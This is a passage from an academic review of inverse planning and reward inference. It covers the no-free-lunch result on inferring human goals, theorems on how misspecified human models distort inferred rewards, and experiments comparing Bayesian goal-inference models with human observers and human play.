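Explicit Bayesian models avoid these absurd pairs by fixing the planner in advance. The Boltzmann rule, for example, excludes a person who always chooses the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a commitment a normative assumption, because it determines what counts as a mistake and observation cannot establish it. The theorem shows that inferring wants from behaviour requires a human model, so it is not an objection to using one. It also shows that the designer cannot tell from the data whether the chosen model is right.

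### Christiano's argument and the reply from psychology

As Christiano argues, goal inference stays hard even with unlimited data and computing power, because predicting a person's behaviour perfectly does not separate their mistakes from their aims. Christiano also doubts that anyone can write down a model of those mistakes. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, rather than from a rational agent with added noise, so a full account of how people fall short of rationality may be no easier to write than a full account of human behaviour. A principled account of what the brain optimizes might even identify reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to pursue. Christiano's argument goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which shows that inferring goals requires assumptions beyond the observed behaviour but leaves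 open how hard those assumptions are to find.

One reply is that psychology can supply the necessary assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity, because the theorem applies to people too. Researchers could try to discover these assumptions and build them into a system. Psychologists and economists have already documented many systematic biases, such as overweighting immediate rewards, and some inverse planners infer a person's biases and preferences together. However, learning the biases from data also requires assumptions.

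A more ambitious version of the reply has the observer assume that people choose well given their limited thinking time and computation, even when they appear to make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann think this approach could in theory explain many biases but seems extremely difficult in practice. It also assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption they reject.

Christiano accepts that cognitive science might answer the question, but thinks it is more likely to show that the question was not well defined. Some evidence supports this doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. The order of questions in a survey can also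 change what people report about their values.

The reply from psychology seems strongest for everyday requests. Almost everyone would agree that a person who walks to a closed cafe wanted a drink and did not know it was closed. An assistant that shared such assumptions could be about as helpful as a considerate colleague. The reply is weaker where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, for example when someone decides how much to give up now for their old age. Experiments can measure how people make that trade-off, but not how much of their choice is a mistake.

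A language model can learn many of these shared assumptions from human text, because people often write about what others want and what mistakes they make. But treating those statements as accurate is itself an assumption about people.

### Which errors do harm

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, computer scientists at Oxford, analyse systems that infer a person's reward function using a fixed but wrong model of the person. The person has a true reward function R\* and acts according to some rule g, so the observer sees the behaviour g(R\*). The system assumes a different rule f and infers a reward function R for which f(R) = g(R\*). They assume unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the model.

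Skalse and Abate (2023) use two standards of success. The stricter one requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one. The Boltzmann model still meets this standard if β is wrong, but not if any other part of the model is wrong. A wrong β only multiplies the inferred rewards by a constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

The looser standard requires only that the same policies be optimal. The Boltzmann model meets it whenever the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one. The unreliable walker with β = 0.25 satisfies this condition, but the walker with the false belief does not, because their most likely step is left and B is on the right. A model that assumes people always choose optimally fails both standards if it is wrong in any way.

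Both standards are all-or-nothing, so they cannot distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces them with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward function at that distance from the true one is little better than a random guess. A small distance guarantees that a system that optimizes one reward function loses little reward as measured by the other.

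They call a human model ε-robust to a given kind of error if the inferred reward function is always within ε of the true one. The inferred reward function must also be within ε when the model is correct, and the person must never behave in a way that the model treats as impossible. They prove that the Boltzmann model is ε-robust if and only if the person behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward function is within ε of the real person's. Any departure from Boltzmann rationality must therefore be equivalent to a small change in what the person wants.

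Many ordinary errors violate this condition. One is a wrong discount rate γ, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. In Skalse and Abate's example, a person can go straight to an end point or stop at a middle point on the way. Suppose we add 90 to the reward for reaching the middle point and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it. If the person's γ is 0.9, the changes cancel (90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0), so the person behaves as before. If γ is 0.91, the changes reduce the value of the detour by 1. With 9,000 and 10,000 in place of 90 and 100, they reduce it by 100.

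An observer who assumes γ = 0.91 therefore sees identical behaviour from two people whose reward functions, by the observer's own calculation, are very different. The observer infers the same reward function for both people, and it can't be close to both of theirs. With larger numbers, the same thing happens however small the mismatch in γ. This matters in practice because studies give a wide range of estimates of how much people discount the future.

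An error about dynamics, meaning what each action does, has a similar effect. Suppose a person on a grid believes the floor is slippery, so that trying to move right takes them right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so the person behaves identically under either if the rewards for the other directions also match in this way. On a floor that isn't slippery, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left. An observer who assumes the person knows the floor isn't slippery cannot tell which reward function the person has.

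Small, unspecified departures from the Boltzmann rule can also lead to wrong inferences about reward. Someone with a very slight preference for A behaves almost exactly like someone with a very slight preference for B, so a tiny deviation can make one look like the other, even though their reward functions rank policies in opposite orders. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't exclude such weak preferences in general, because large rewards can mostly cancel and leave only a slight preference.

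| What the human model gets wrong | Best guarantee over all reward functions |
|---|---|
| β | Same ranking of policies (distance 0) |
| Discount rate, by any amount | None below 0.5 |
| Dynamics, by any amount | None below 0.5 |
| Any small change in behaviour | None below 1 |

The theorem in the first row concerns unlimited data, so it doesn't conflict with the two-goal example, which had only two steps and where a wrong β turned 0.73 into 0.98. An assistant usually has to act while several goals are still plausible, and a wrong β can then make it act when it should have asked. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant can also matter if the assistant weighs how much the user cares about something against a downside it measures separately, such as an interruption.

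Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bring these results together and argue that new human models are likely to share the weaknesses, since the proofs assume very little about how people choose. They leave open what happens with hyperbolic discounting, which describes people better than a fixed discount factor γ. Even if a standard human model is correct, it can't guarantee that a reward function inferred in one environment will lead to the right behaviour in another with different dynamics. The same limit applies to an assistant that learns what a user wants in one setting and acts on it in a new one.

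They recommend checking inferred reward functions carefully, combining behaviour with other evidence, and designing systems that allow for errors in the reward function. But all their negative results are about worst cases. A single pair of reward functions that the model confuses is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if the model handles nearly every other pair well.

### A bound on the error

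Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether better human models reliably lead to better inferences. They represent the reward function by a list of numbers, θ. The systems they study choose the θ that makes the observed actions most likely, instead of computing a posterior. With plenty of data, a posterior would usually concentrate around the same value. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the assumed and real behaviour, which is 0 when the two match.

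Their first theorem is pessimistic, and applies to any task with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible. Each recorded action is the one this human was most likely to take, so the error does not come from unusual observations.

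The proof chooses the human's bias to match the observed actions. In the example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether low or high numbers bring more reward. The observer sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But when θ is close to 0, this person hugely overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, their overall behaviour barely differs from what the model predicts, yet the inference is almost as wrong as it can be. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

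The second theorem excludes these quirks by assuming that both the real and the assumed policies are strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, if we plot the log-probability of an action against θ, the curve has a single peak and bends downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The theorem then gives a bound:

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π\* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ\* is the true value and θ̃ the inferred one, while π\* is the person's real policy and π̃ the assumed one. The left side averages the squared error over possible sets of observations, and the right side averages the divergence over the situations the person actually encounters. A human model with half the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. The bound holds because a slight change to a sharply curved peak moves its top only a little. If c is small, the peak is nearly flat and the bound may be too loose to be useful.

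Log-concavity seems natural in simple choices. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not make them switch to vanilla. But log-concavity can fail when choices involve planning over several steps. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. The probability of going up then has two peaks as a function of θ, so the theorem does not apply. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its conditions fail could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

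They also derive bounds for two common biases. If the person is wrong about the dynamics, or cares too much about immediate rewards, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants are very large. With five actions, a maximum reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, the bound for wrong dynamics is 75,000 times the error in the transition probabilities. An error of 0.01 therefore gives a bound of 750, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. Experiments are needed to find out whether the real errors are small.

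### The gridworld and Lunar Lander tests

The first experiments used three small mazes, each an eight-by-four grid with walls, lava, a distant goal and a nearer waypoint. Reaching the waypoint was worth 1 and reaching the goal was worth θ, which the system had to infer from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. The true value was 3. Moves went in the wrong direction 30 per cent of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal when the waypoint was safer. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint.

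In all three mazes, the error in θ was small when real behaviour diverged only slightly from assumed behaviour, and it grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same misconception about the dynamics caused a larger error in one maze than in the others, but it also changed the person's behaviour more there. The change in behaviour was therefore a better predictor of the error than the size of the misconception.

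The second set used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft on a pad. Here θ was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the thrusters would accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning to play. For each degree of bias, the researchers drew ten datasets of 10,000 observations. The results matched those from the mazes.

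They then collected games from ten people in their own research community at Berkeley and trained a network to imitate the pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers began with a human model that assumed near-perfect play and blended in more and more of the imitation network. As the model came closer to the human play, the error in θ fell, and a small error in the model never produced a terrible inference.

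These tests are encouraging but narrow. Each had only one unknown number, while a user's request may depend on hundreds of considerations. The "human" in the last test was a network that averaged ten people, so the test could not show how well a model fits any one of them. Blending in the true behaviour also moves the model straight towards the right answer, which researchers don't have when they improve a human model in practice. They may fix one bias and leave another that the first had partly cancelled out.

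### Why the results are compatible

Skalse and Abate criticize the optimistic theorem for assuming that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also point out that Hong and colleagues mostly don't examine whether log-concavity holds in typical cases, and that the squared distance between reward functions can mislead. Doubling every reward may move a reward function a long way without changing which policies are better, and two tiny reward functions with opposite signs are close together even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

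The theorems do not contradict each other. Both groups agree that no guarantee is possible if any reward function and any small error are allowed. The optimistic theorem adds assumptions that exclude the worst cases and bounds the average error. Skalse and Abate's theorems omit those assumptions, so a single bad case is enough to rule out a guarantee.

The sharpest apparent conflict is over discounting. Skalse and Abate show that any error in γ can be disastrous, but in the mazes small errors did little harm. The disastrous case needs at least two rewards that the system can adjust against each other, such as the 9,000 and the 10,000. In the mazes, only the value of the goal was unknown, so the system had no second reward to adjust against it. Skalse and Abate similarly note in their 2023 paper that a wrong γ may do no harm if reward functions can reward only a single step, because γ then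 no longer affects which policies are best.

An inverse planner with a short list of goals is close to this favourable case, since each hypothesis rewards reaching one state. A frontier assistant needs a much larger hypothesis space, including trade-offs among many things the user cares about. The more freely these trade-offs can vary, the more possible rewards there are that cancel. Widening the hypothesis space makes it more likely to include the user's real goal, but weakens the guarantee against errors from a wrong human model.

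A good prior can recover some of that protection. Suppose the true reward function belongs to a set of plausible ones with probability 0.95, and the system chooses from that set whenever a member fits the data. If the human model is robust within the set, Skalse and Abate show that the inferred reward function will be close to the true one with probability at least 0.95. The set could consist of simple reward functions, which would exclude those with huge rewards that nearly cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity fails when the planner is also unknown, but their result does not rule this out because the designer has already fixed the planner here. That planner must still be accurate enough for the guarantee to hold.

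### Whether a reward function is the right thing to infer

All these theorems assume that the person has a true reward function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, 2024) argues that this is often the wrong way to represent what people value. A reward function puts every outcome on a single scale, but people may hold values that they cannot compare in this way. They also often form their preferences as they go, by reasoning about what matters to them, so there may be no complete set of preferences to discover.

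For example, someone may be unable to choose between a job abroad and staying near an ailing parent. The Boltzmann rule treats this hesitation as evidence that the two options have nearly equal value, so a modest pay rise should make the job the likely choice. With β = 2, adding 1 to the job's value raises the probability of choosing it from 0.5 to 0.88. If the person still hesitates after the rise, the rule implies that they care little about the money or choose erratically. But they may care a great deal about both options and have no common scale for comparing them.

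The objection is notable because Zhi-Xuan is also a leading advocate of inverse planning. The objection applies to reward functions, which Bayes' rule does not require. A system can compute a posterior over concrete goals, such as a table laid for three, without assuming that the person could rank every possible outcome. The four authors propose that an AI system should follow normative standards that suit its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects could negotiate and agree on. The system would still need to infer what a user is trying to do, but how it should help would depend on the agreed standards as well as the inferred goal.

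## Experiments comparing Bayesian models with human observers

Psychologists study which assumptions people use to infer one another's goals by showing them short scenes of someone moving about and asking what that person wants. They then compare the answers with a Bayesian model's posterior for the same scenes.

The usual measure of agreement is the correlation r between the model's probabilities and the participants' average ratings. An r of 1 means that the two have a perfect increasing linear relation, and an r of 0 means that they have no linear relation. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a model whose probabilities run only from 0.4 to 0.6 can correlate perfectly with ratings that run from 0 to 1. A high r therefore shows that people and the model agree on which goals are more likely, but not that they are equally confident.

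### Moving agents in mazes

In their 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. Letters marked three possible goals, and a wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Another 16 people watched longer paths and judged which goal the dot had been aiming for at an earlier point. A third group of 23 watched up to four paths that ended in the same place, then predicted the route from a new starting point.

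The researchers tested three goal priors: a single fixed goal, a goal that could change on the way, and a fixed goal with a possible subgoal. They compared these with a simple rule that takes the goal to be whatever the dot moved towards in its latest move. The table gives cross-validated correlations, which limit the advantage a model gains from extra parameters.

| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoals | Latest move only |
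|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal in hindsight | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the first task, the simple rule did almost as well as the best Bayesian model because most scenes had an obvious answer. Their ratings differed when the last few moves fitted two goals equally well. If the dot had gone around the wall instead of through the gap in it, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, since a dot heading for B would have taken the gap. The rule doesn't take the detour into account, so it rates A and B about equal.

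No single prior was best in every task. Baker and colleagues suggest that people assume a type of goal that suits the behaviour they are watching. In each experiment, the prior that best matched people's ratings also made the whole set of scenes most probable. But the researchers wrote the three priors, and an assistant would need some way to determine which types of goal to consider.

The best value of β also changed, from 2.0 in the first task to 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third. The correlations stayed high over a range of values around the best one, so the change matters little for matching the pattern of ratings. It matters much more for a system that acts on its confidence, as in the earlier two-goal example.

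### Beliefs, desires and percepts

In the 2017 food-truck study, Baker and colleagues also tested judgments about beliefs. Sixteen people watched a student walk around campus and rated how much he liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far parking spot. In a second experiment, 176 people saw a path but not the three food carts along it, and rated six possible arrangements of the carts. They knew the walker's order of preference and that two of the carts might be closed. The model had to infer which arrangement would lead someone with those preferences to take that path.

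The first rival model assumed that the walker already knew where everything was, and the second assumed that walking took no effort. The last used only cues such as movement towards a truck, without modelling mental states.

| Judgement | Full model | All-knowing walker | Free walking | Motion cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desires | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Beliefs | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
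| Location of the carts | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The motion cues matched people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but most of the predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each. The researchers also had to fit 10 weights to the ratings in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second. The Bayesian model used the same principles in both, which is good evidence that it captures something general about these judgements.

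The evidence for desires is weaker than the 73 scenes in the first experiment might suggest, because the scenes were of only seven basic types and people's desire ratings hardly varied within a type. After controlling for type, the model's predictions for individual scenes had almost no relation to the ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). The researchers had also excluded five of the original 78 scenes because the walker's path was not consistent with rational behaviour, which an assistant would have to deal with.

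### Actors who make mistakes

Sensible people also take paths that look irrational. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models an actor who plans only a few steps ahead before moving, sometimes confuses the goal with a similar one, and occasionally carries out an action they didn't intend.

In one test, 18 people watched an actor in a maze try to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. In one scene, the actor uses a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting the other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. As soon as the first door opened, both the people and the new model inferred that the actor wanted the red gem, even though it was now out of reach. The standard Boltzmann model, which assumes that the actor has planned all the way to the end, shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still reachable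 without a key.

In the other test, 27 people watched an actor stack lettered blocks to spell one of five listed words. When the actor spelled "paer", people and the new model favoured "pear". The Boltzmann model favoured words like "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Across all the scenes, the new model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, higher than that of the Boltzmann model or any version with one kind of mistake removed. But in the maze, models that allowed only for slips did slightly better on scenes that contained only slips. With the blocks, the Boltzmann model did surprisingly well on short-sighted plans, probably because the actor had to undo only one or two moves, which random error could account for. Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's parameters to maximize its correlation with the same ratings they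 used to evaluate it, though the new model still did best under most of the settings they tried.

People did not need to identify a mistake to infer the intended goal. When asked afterwards, 81 per cent noticed that something had gone wrong in the maze and 70 per cent in the block scenes, but they correctly identified slips in the block scenes only 20 per cent of the time.

### Pauses, easy goals and impossible ones

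Observers have other evidence of a person's goal besides actions. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) tested the effect of pauses and of whether a goal could be reached, using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 95. Participants first solved puzzles themselves, some of them impossible, and then judged which of two places another player was pushing a box towards.

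Before seeing any moves, people favoured a reachable goal over an unreachable one 61 per cent of the time. A simpler preference for easy goals explained most of this. Zhang and colleagues gave each goal a difficulty score s, equal to the number of moves in its shortest solution plus 5, with a cap for goals with very long solutions or none. The prior for goal A over goal B is s_B / (s_A + s_B). If A takes 5 moves and B takes 15, the scores are 10 and 20, and A gets a prior of 0.67. Across 20 puzzles, these priors had a correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings, so the usual assumption that all goals are equally likely at the start does not describe human observers well.

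Reachability hardly mattered once people saw an informative move. Their confidence in the reachable goal started at 0.56, then rose to 0.81 or fell to 0.24 depending on the move. Pauses had a smaller effect. In puzzles with one easy goal and one hard one, confidence in the easy goal rose from 0.69 to 0.86 after a quick move and to 0.75 after a slow one.

The researchers then compared ways of calculating the likelihood. A planner that alternates between brief planning and moving matched the observers far better than one that finds an optimal solution before starting. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the optimal planner could not handle unreachable goals and the designers had made the moves in many puzzles uninformative to it. But the result agrees with Alanqary and colleagues' finding that people expect others to plan as they go.

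### Many routes to one goal

The evidence so far favours some form of inverse planning, but *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (Nakahashi and Yamada, 2018) reports a setting where the full version does worse. An agent walks around a grid collecting parts, such as a square, a triangle and a circle, to build one of four products. The grid contains several copies of each part, so the agent can build the same product in many ways. Full inverse planning considers all of these ways.

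Suppose a robot picks up the parts for an orange key, but by a longer route than necessary. Full inverse planning implies that the robot probably wants something else, because a robot that wanted the orange key would have taken the shorter route. Nakahashi and Yamada expected people to say it wanted the orange key anyway, since few observers would work out that a shorter route existed. Their alternative model gives higher probability to plans that are easy to predict from what the agent has done so far, judged by how much walking remains. Taken literally, the model describes an odd agent whose actions determine its plan, but they intend it to describe a shortcut that observers take.

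With 47 participants and nine tasks, the alternative's predictions had a correlation of 0.916 with the average ratings, compared with 0.765 for the full inverse planning model. The full model fitted less well on more complex tasks. Its fit correlated at −0.71 with the number of kinds of part still to collect, while the alternative's fit showed no such decline. The full model did especially badly in three tasks where more than one kind remained.

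Nakahashi and Yamada used only nine tasks and designed each so that the two models would favour different answers. The experiment shows which model people follow when the models disagree, but not how often the models disagree in ordinary life. Some participants' answers also matched the full model better. Still, the decline appeared with at most three kinds of part left to collect, and people using software have many more ways to reach a goal. The result also fits the complexity theorems, which imply that people cannot be solving the general problem exactly.

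Averaging across participants makes both models look better than they would for individuals. The full model's correlation with the group average was 0.765, but its average correlation with individual participants was 0.51.

### Bodies, physics and other people

More recent experiments use richer scenes. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) object that earlier models treat a person as a point on a grid. A point is enough to predict someone's route to a landmark, but not if they use a wheelchair and the ground is uneven. Their model chooses actions such as picking up a block, computes how the hands would move, and simulates how gravity affects the objects. It can find plans that a planner without gravity misses, such as removing one block so that the blocks above it drop into place. It uses the Boltzmann rule, treating plans whose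 movements take less energy as more likely.

In Shah and colleagues' first experiment, which was preregistered, 60 people judged goals and actions in block-building scenes. Across several experiments on building and obstacle courses, the model matched people's judgments more closely than simple distance rules, a version of the model without gravity, or OpenAI's GPT-5 did. The comparison with GPT-5 is already out of date, and Shah and colleagues supplied the model's list of possible actions by hand.

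Some movements have no physical goal. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose that people recognize a movement as a signal because it would make no sense as an attempt to do anything else. They used a goal-inference model to calculate how badly every physical goal explained each of 23 moving-dot paths, and compared the results with people's ratings of whether the dot was communicating. The correlation was 0.77. The model's ratings were too low for paths that went back and forth, and too high for paths that meandered in one direction. People apparently also care how quickly a movement rules out a practical purpose. Leaving out these two types of path raised the correlation to 0.90, but the researchers chose which types to exclude after seeing the model's errors.

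This is one of the few findings here with a direct replication. A simpler measure, how far a path departs from the shortest one, correlated with the ratings at 0.80 in the first study and 0.87 in the replication. When Royka and colleagues added obstacles that explained the same movements, the average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 out of 7. They found the same intuitions about filmed hand movements among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in Bolivia, so the effect is not limited to the students and online volunteers who usually take part.

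Other work adds a second agent. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends the method to social relationships and tests each model on scenarios not used to fit it. For *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), Ying, Huang and colleagues made animations of two shapes that help, ignore or obstruct each other. Each shape has one of 36 goals, which gives 1,296 pairs of goals before counting differences in how strong the shapes are or how they feel about each other. The model, SIMPLE, samples from these possibilities, simulates each sample in a physics engine and compares the result with the animation.

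### Matching observers and recovering the goal

These experiments bear on whether inverse planning describes how people interpret others and whether it correctly identifies what the actor wanted. A high correlation with observers' judgments supports the first claim. Testing the second requires knowing the actor's goal and checking the model's answer against it. An assistant mainly needs inverse planning to identify the goal correctly.

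The food-truck correlations cannot support the second claim, because the students were fictional. The researchers drew their paths and compared the model's inferences only with other people's judgements. Baker and colleagues point out that people may assume others are rational even where they are not. They think the two claims are most likely to both hold in simple tasks such as walking to get food, where people probably plan well and have learned to expect this of others. The claims may not both hold for the kinds of choice in which behavioural economists find systematic errors. Settling this requires data on how people actually act.

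Ying and colleagues knew which goal each simulated shape was pursuing, so they could measure both how accurate observers were and how closely they agreed. They had 200 people judge 100 animations, with 20 people per animation. The observers agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.92 between the average goal ratings of two randomly chosen halves of the group, but they identified the correct goal only 78 per cent of the time. A model that perfectly reproduced a typical observer's answers would therefore misidentify the goal about 22 per cent of the time.

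SIMPLE was about as accurate as people in three of the four types of scene. It did worst when both shapes wanted the same object in different places. It got 59 per cent right, compared with 76 per cent for people, though the model's figure is uncertain because there were few such scenes. In one such scene, a shape steals a ball to take it to its own corner. SIMPLE mostly inferred that this shape wanted to thwart the other, when it was competing for the ball.

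The Sokoban study suggests that observers can also neglect useful evidence. When participants solved the puzzles themselves, they spent an average of 2.8 seconds on the key move towards an easy goal and 7.8 seconds on the one towards a hard goal. A long pause should be a fairly good sign of a hard goal, but observers became more confident in the easy goal even after a long pause. The model that best matched their judgments did not use timing. A system designed to recover the player's goal would probably be more accurate if it did.

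In the parts-collecting task, the two aims may require different models. If the agent always takes the shortest route, full inverse planning is right and the observers are wrong. If the agent is a person who also misses shorter routes, the observers' mental shortcut may be more accurate. Nakahashi and Yamada designed the paths, so their experiment cannot show which case applies.

Matching human observers' judgments still has some value for an assistant. People often phrase a request or make a gesture so that another person will understand it, and a system that interprets these signals as a person would is then likely to be right. This applies less to actions people take without an audience in mind, such as editing a file or browsing a website.

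### How researchers built the scenes

In experiments where researchers know the actor's goal, they have usually created the actor too. Alanqary and colleagues designed their scenes to contain the three kinds of mistake in their model. The model represents a confused speller as someone who scrambles the letters of a word, and the misspelled towers in the scenes were scrambled words. The animations of Ying and colleagues show simulated agents in a simulated physical world, and SIMPLE interprets them by simulating agents and physics. When the scenes and the model share assumptions, good results show that the inference works if the model of the human is about right, but not what happens if that model is wrong, which is the case the misspecification theorems describe.

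Ying and colleagues partly addressed this by having people steer the shapes with a controller. Viewers could not tell the resulting animations from the generated ones. That makes the generated scenes more believable, but it still relies on observers' judgement, and movements that look alike to viewers can differ in ways that affect the posterior. Zhang and colleagues checked this more directly. In puzzles where one move was supposed to reveal the player's goal, 88 per cent of participants with that goal had made that move themselves.

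The scenes were also small, and the researchers nearly always listed the possible goals in advance: two box positions, three gems, four products or five words. The model received the same list, along with an exact description of the layout and the effect of each action. Alanqary and colleagues explicitly do not address how people come up with possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later tested people on block towers without a list of words. Most of these correlations therefore measure how well a model weighs goals it has been given.

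## Experiments on which models predict human behaviour

An inverse planner relies on a model of human behaviour to turn people's actions into probabilities over goals. Researchers can test this model separately by giving people a goal and checking how well the model predicts what they do. A model that fails this test is unlikely to do better when the goal is also unknown.

### A cooking game with idealised partners

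Some of the strongest game-playing systems train without people, by playing against copies of themselves. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue that this does little harm in competitive games, where a human opponent's mistakes only help the system, but that in cooperative games mistakes hurt both players. In one of their examples, an assistant makes a move that would earn the team 8 points if its partner replied perfectly, but the partner chooses wrongly and the team gets 1, the worst possible result.

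"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" describes an experiment with AI assistants in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve as many dishes as they can. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a neural network to imitate the players. One assistant then practised with this network. Two others practised with partners that weren't trained on human play, one with copies of itself and the other with a population of similar agents.

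Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens with one of the assistants. The assistant trained with the imitation network scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. The other assistants had developed rigid routines. In one kitchen, an assistant trained with copies of itself used only the top pot and waited there while its human partner filled the bottom one.

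The imitation network predicted these new players much less well than it predicted simulated ones, but practising with it still helped the assistant. Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for this benefit, that any erratic partner would have made the assistant more adaptable, whether or not it resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but a later result gives it some support. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in one kitchen with an assistant trained on a deliberately varied set of playing styles, and it scored higher with them than an expert human partner did.

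An assistant that can adapt to different partners may still not know what a partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An assistant that had practised with varied partners ignored the tomatoes, added onions and made worthless soup. Its practice partners had differed in style, but all had tried to maximize the score.

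### Consistent habits

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, tested the Boltzmann rule on the same recorded games by using it to predict each player's next action in three of the kitchens. The rule did no better than random guessing, even though the goal was known.

One proposed explanation for the Boltzmann rule's errors is that it assumes each action is chosen independently of earlier ones. Suppose someone can walk to work by route A, B or C, and B is the shortest. If they take A four days running, the rule still predicts B on the fifth day because it treats the earlier choices as unrelated random deviations. But people repeat their choices out of habit, bias or limited attention.

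Laidlaw and Dragan therefore apply the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single actions or routes:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. Better policies are still more likely, but the person keeps following the same one. Each observed action rules out some policies, so by the fifth day the model predicts route A.

There are far too many policies to list, so they trained a neural network to generate a wide variety of good ones. The training used only a model of the kitchen and its scoring, with no recordings of people. Given part of a player's game, which lasted under three minutes in total, the method predicted the player's actions nearly as well as a network trained on many recorded games from the same kitchen.

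The more accurate version used a second network, trained on thousands of simulated games, to predict the next action directly without calculating a posterior over policies. The version that calculated an explicit approximate posterior was slower. Assistants trained with the new human model also scored higher than those trained with the Boltzmann rule, but Laidlaw and Dragan tested them only with a simulated partner.

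They expected the model to improve inference about rewards too, but left that for later work. The model would change how much an observer can learn from repeated actions. In the earlier two-goal example, two left steps raised the probability of A to 0.98 because the Boltzmann rule treats them as independent evidence. If the person picks a direction once and sticks to it, the second step adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.88.

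### Learning biases from data

People depart from the Boltzmann rule in other ways besides habit. A designer could try to list these, or let a system learn them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried the second approach on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by nearby rewards. Half of the 12 kinds also acted with random noise.

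The system had to learn both how each person planned and what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. Both versions of their system assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One version learned the person's way of planning from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 new cases. The other had no known rewards, but started from a network trained to plan perfectly and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

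They scored each method by planning with the rewards it inferred and measuring the share of the maximum true reward this earned. On average across the 12 kinds of people, the version with known rewards earned 90 per cent and the one with the near-perfect start earned 86 per cent. The same kind of network earned 80 per cent when it assumed Boltzmann rationality and 67 per cent when it assumed perfect planning.

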